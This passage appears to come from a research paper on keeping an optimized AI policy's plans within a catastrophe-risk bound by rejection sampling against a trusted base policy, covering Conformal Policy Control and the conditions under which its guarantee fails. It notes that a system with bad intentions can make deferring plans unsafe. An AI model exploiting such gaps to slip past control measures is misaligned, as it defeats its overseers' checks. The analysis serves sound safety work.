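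The closest precedent is quasi-rejection sampling, introduced by Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*. They accept an object x with probability min(1, R(x)/(Mq(x))), where q(x) is the sampler's probability of producing x and M is a constant, and prove that the output distribution is proportional to the smaller of R(x) and Mq(x). In one example, they use draws from a Poisson distribution with mean 10 to sample from one with mean 11. Exact rejection sampling is impossible there because the ratio of the target probability to the sampler's probability has no upper limit, but the capped version came within a total variation distance of 0.0001 of the target while accepting a quarter of the draws.

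Eikema and colleagues wanted more faithful samples and didn't need a cost guarantee. Their test requires q(x), which is hard to compute when an object can be built in many orders. The trajectory version replaces q(x) with P<sub>F</sub>(τ) and P<sub>B</sub>(τ | x), which are both products of step probabilities.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the sampler directly with a trusted policy. Its rule samples each plan in proportion to the smaller of two values, the plan's probability under the optimized policy and a cap times its probability under the trusted policy. The rule doesn't need the utility function, but it also doesn't restore the intended proportions among plans below the cap.

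Prinster and colleagues' main contribution is a way to choose the cap. The user sets a tolerated violation rate, and the method estimates the rate at each cap by reweighting data from the trusted policy. It searches upward from the safest cap and stops before the estimate, plus an allowance for the next unseen case, exceeds the tolerance. Simply choosing the most aggressive policy that looks safe would favour policies whose risk the data happen to understate, which is another form of hidden selection. Prinster and colleagues prove that the average violation rate stays within the tolerance, apart from a term for how much the chosen cap depends on any single observation.

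In a test on designing sequences of 32 symbols, over 80% of the uncontrolled policy's samples soon broke the constraints. Limiting this share kept optimization stable, and limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better sequences, probably because the policy wasted fewer evaluations.

Catastrophic outcomes require much lower tolerances than these. With n observations and a violation counted as 1, the allowance for the next case is at least 1/(n + 1). Certifying a rate of one in 10,000 therefore takes at least 9,999 observations from the trusted policy, even if none of them shows a violation. The guarantee is also an average over situations, so it can hold while the risk in one kind of situation is much higher.

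### Conditions on the guarantee

Like the reward b(x)w(U(x)), the rejection test needs a base that assigns a probability to every plan, such as a language model. The values of P<sub>F</sub> in the test must also match how the system samples. If the software calculates them at a temperature of 1 but samples at 0.6, the guarantee fails.

The bound holds only if the user takes the first plan that passes. Choosing the best of 16 accepted plans multiplies the bound by 16 again. The bound also applies to each decision separately, so at a risk of 0.000123 per decision, a thousand decisions have about a 12% chance of at least one catastrophe. If a plan leaves later choices to the same system, those choices need the test too.

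The proof also assumes that a plan's cost doesn't depend on who proposes it. "Ask the assistant again tomorrow" may be safe when careful people write it, but it is less safe if it comes from a system with bad intentions that will also give tomorrow's answer.

The test can only reject what the sampler draws, so it can't restore modes the sampler misses. If the sampler covers only half the target and the test draws again after each rejection, ρ is at most 0.5 when M is the average weight, so the limit on the density ratio at least doubles. If the test instead replaces each rejected draw with one from the base, the limit barely changes, but at least half the plans are ordinary.

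The test also can't make the base safer. If careful people's plans ended in catastrophe once in 1,000 decisions, the same limit at β = 5 would allow a risk of about 1.2% per decision.
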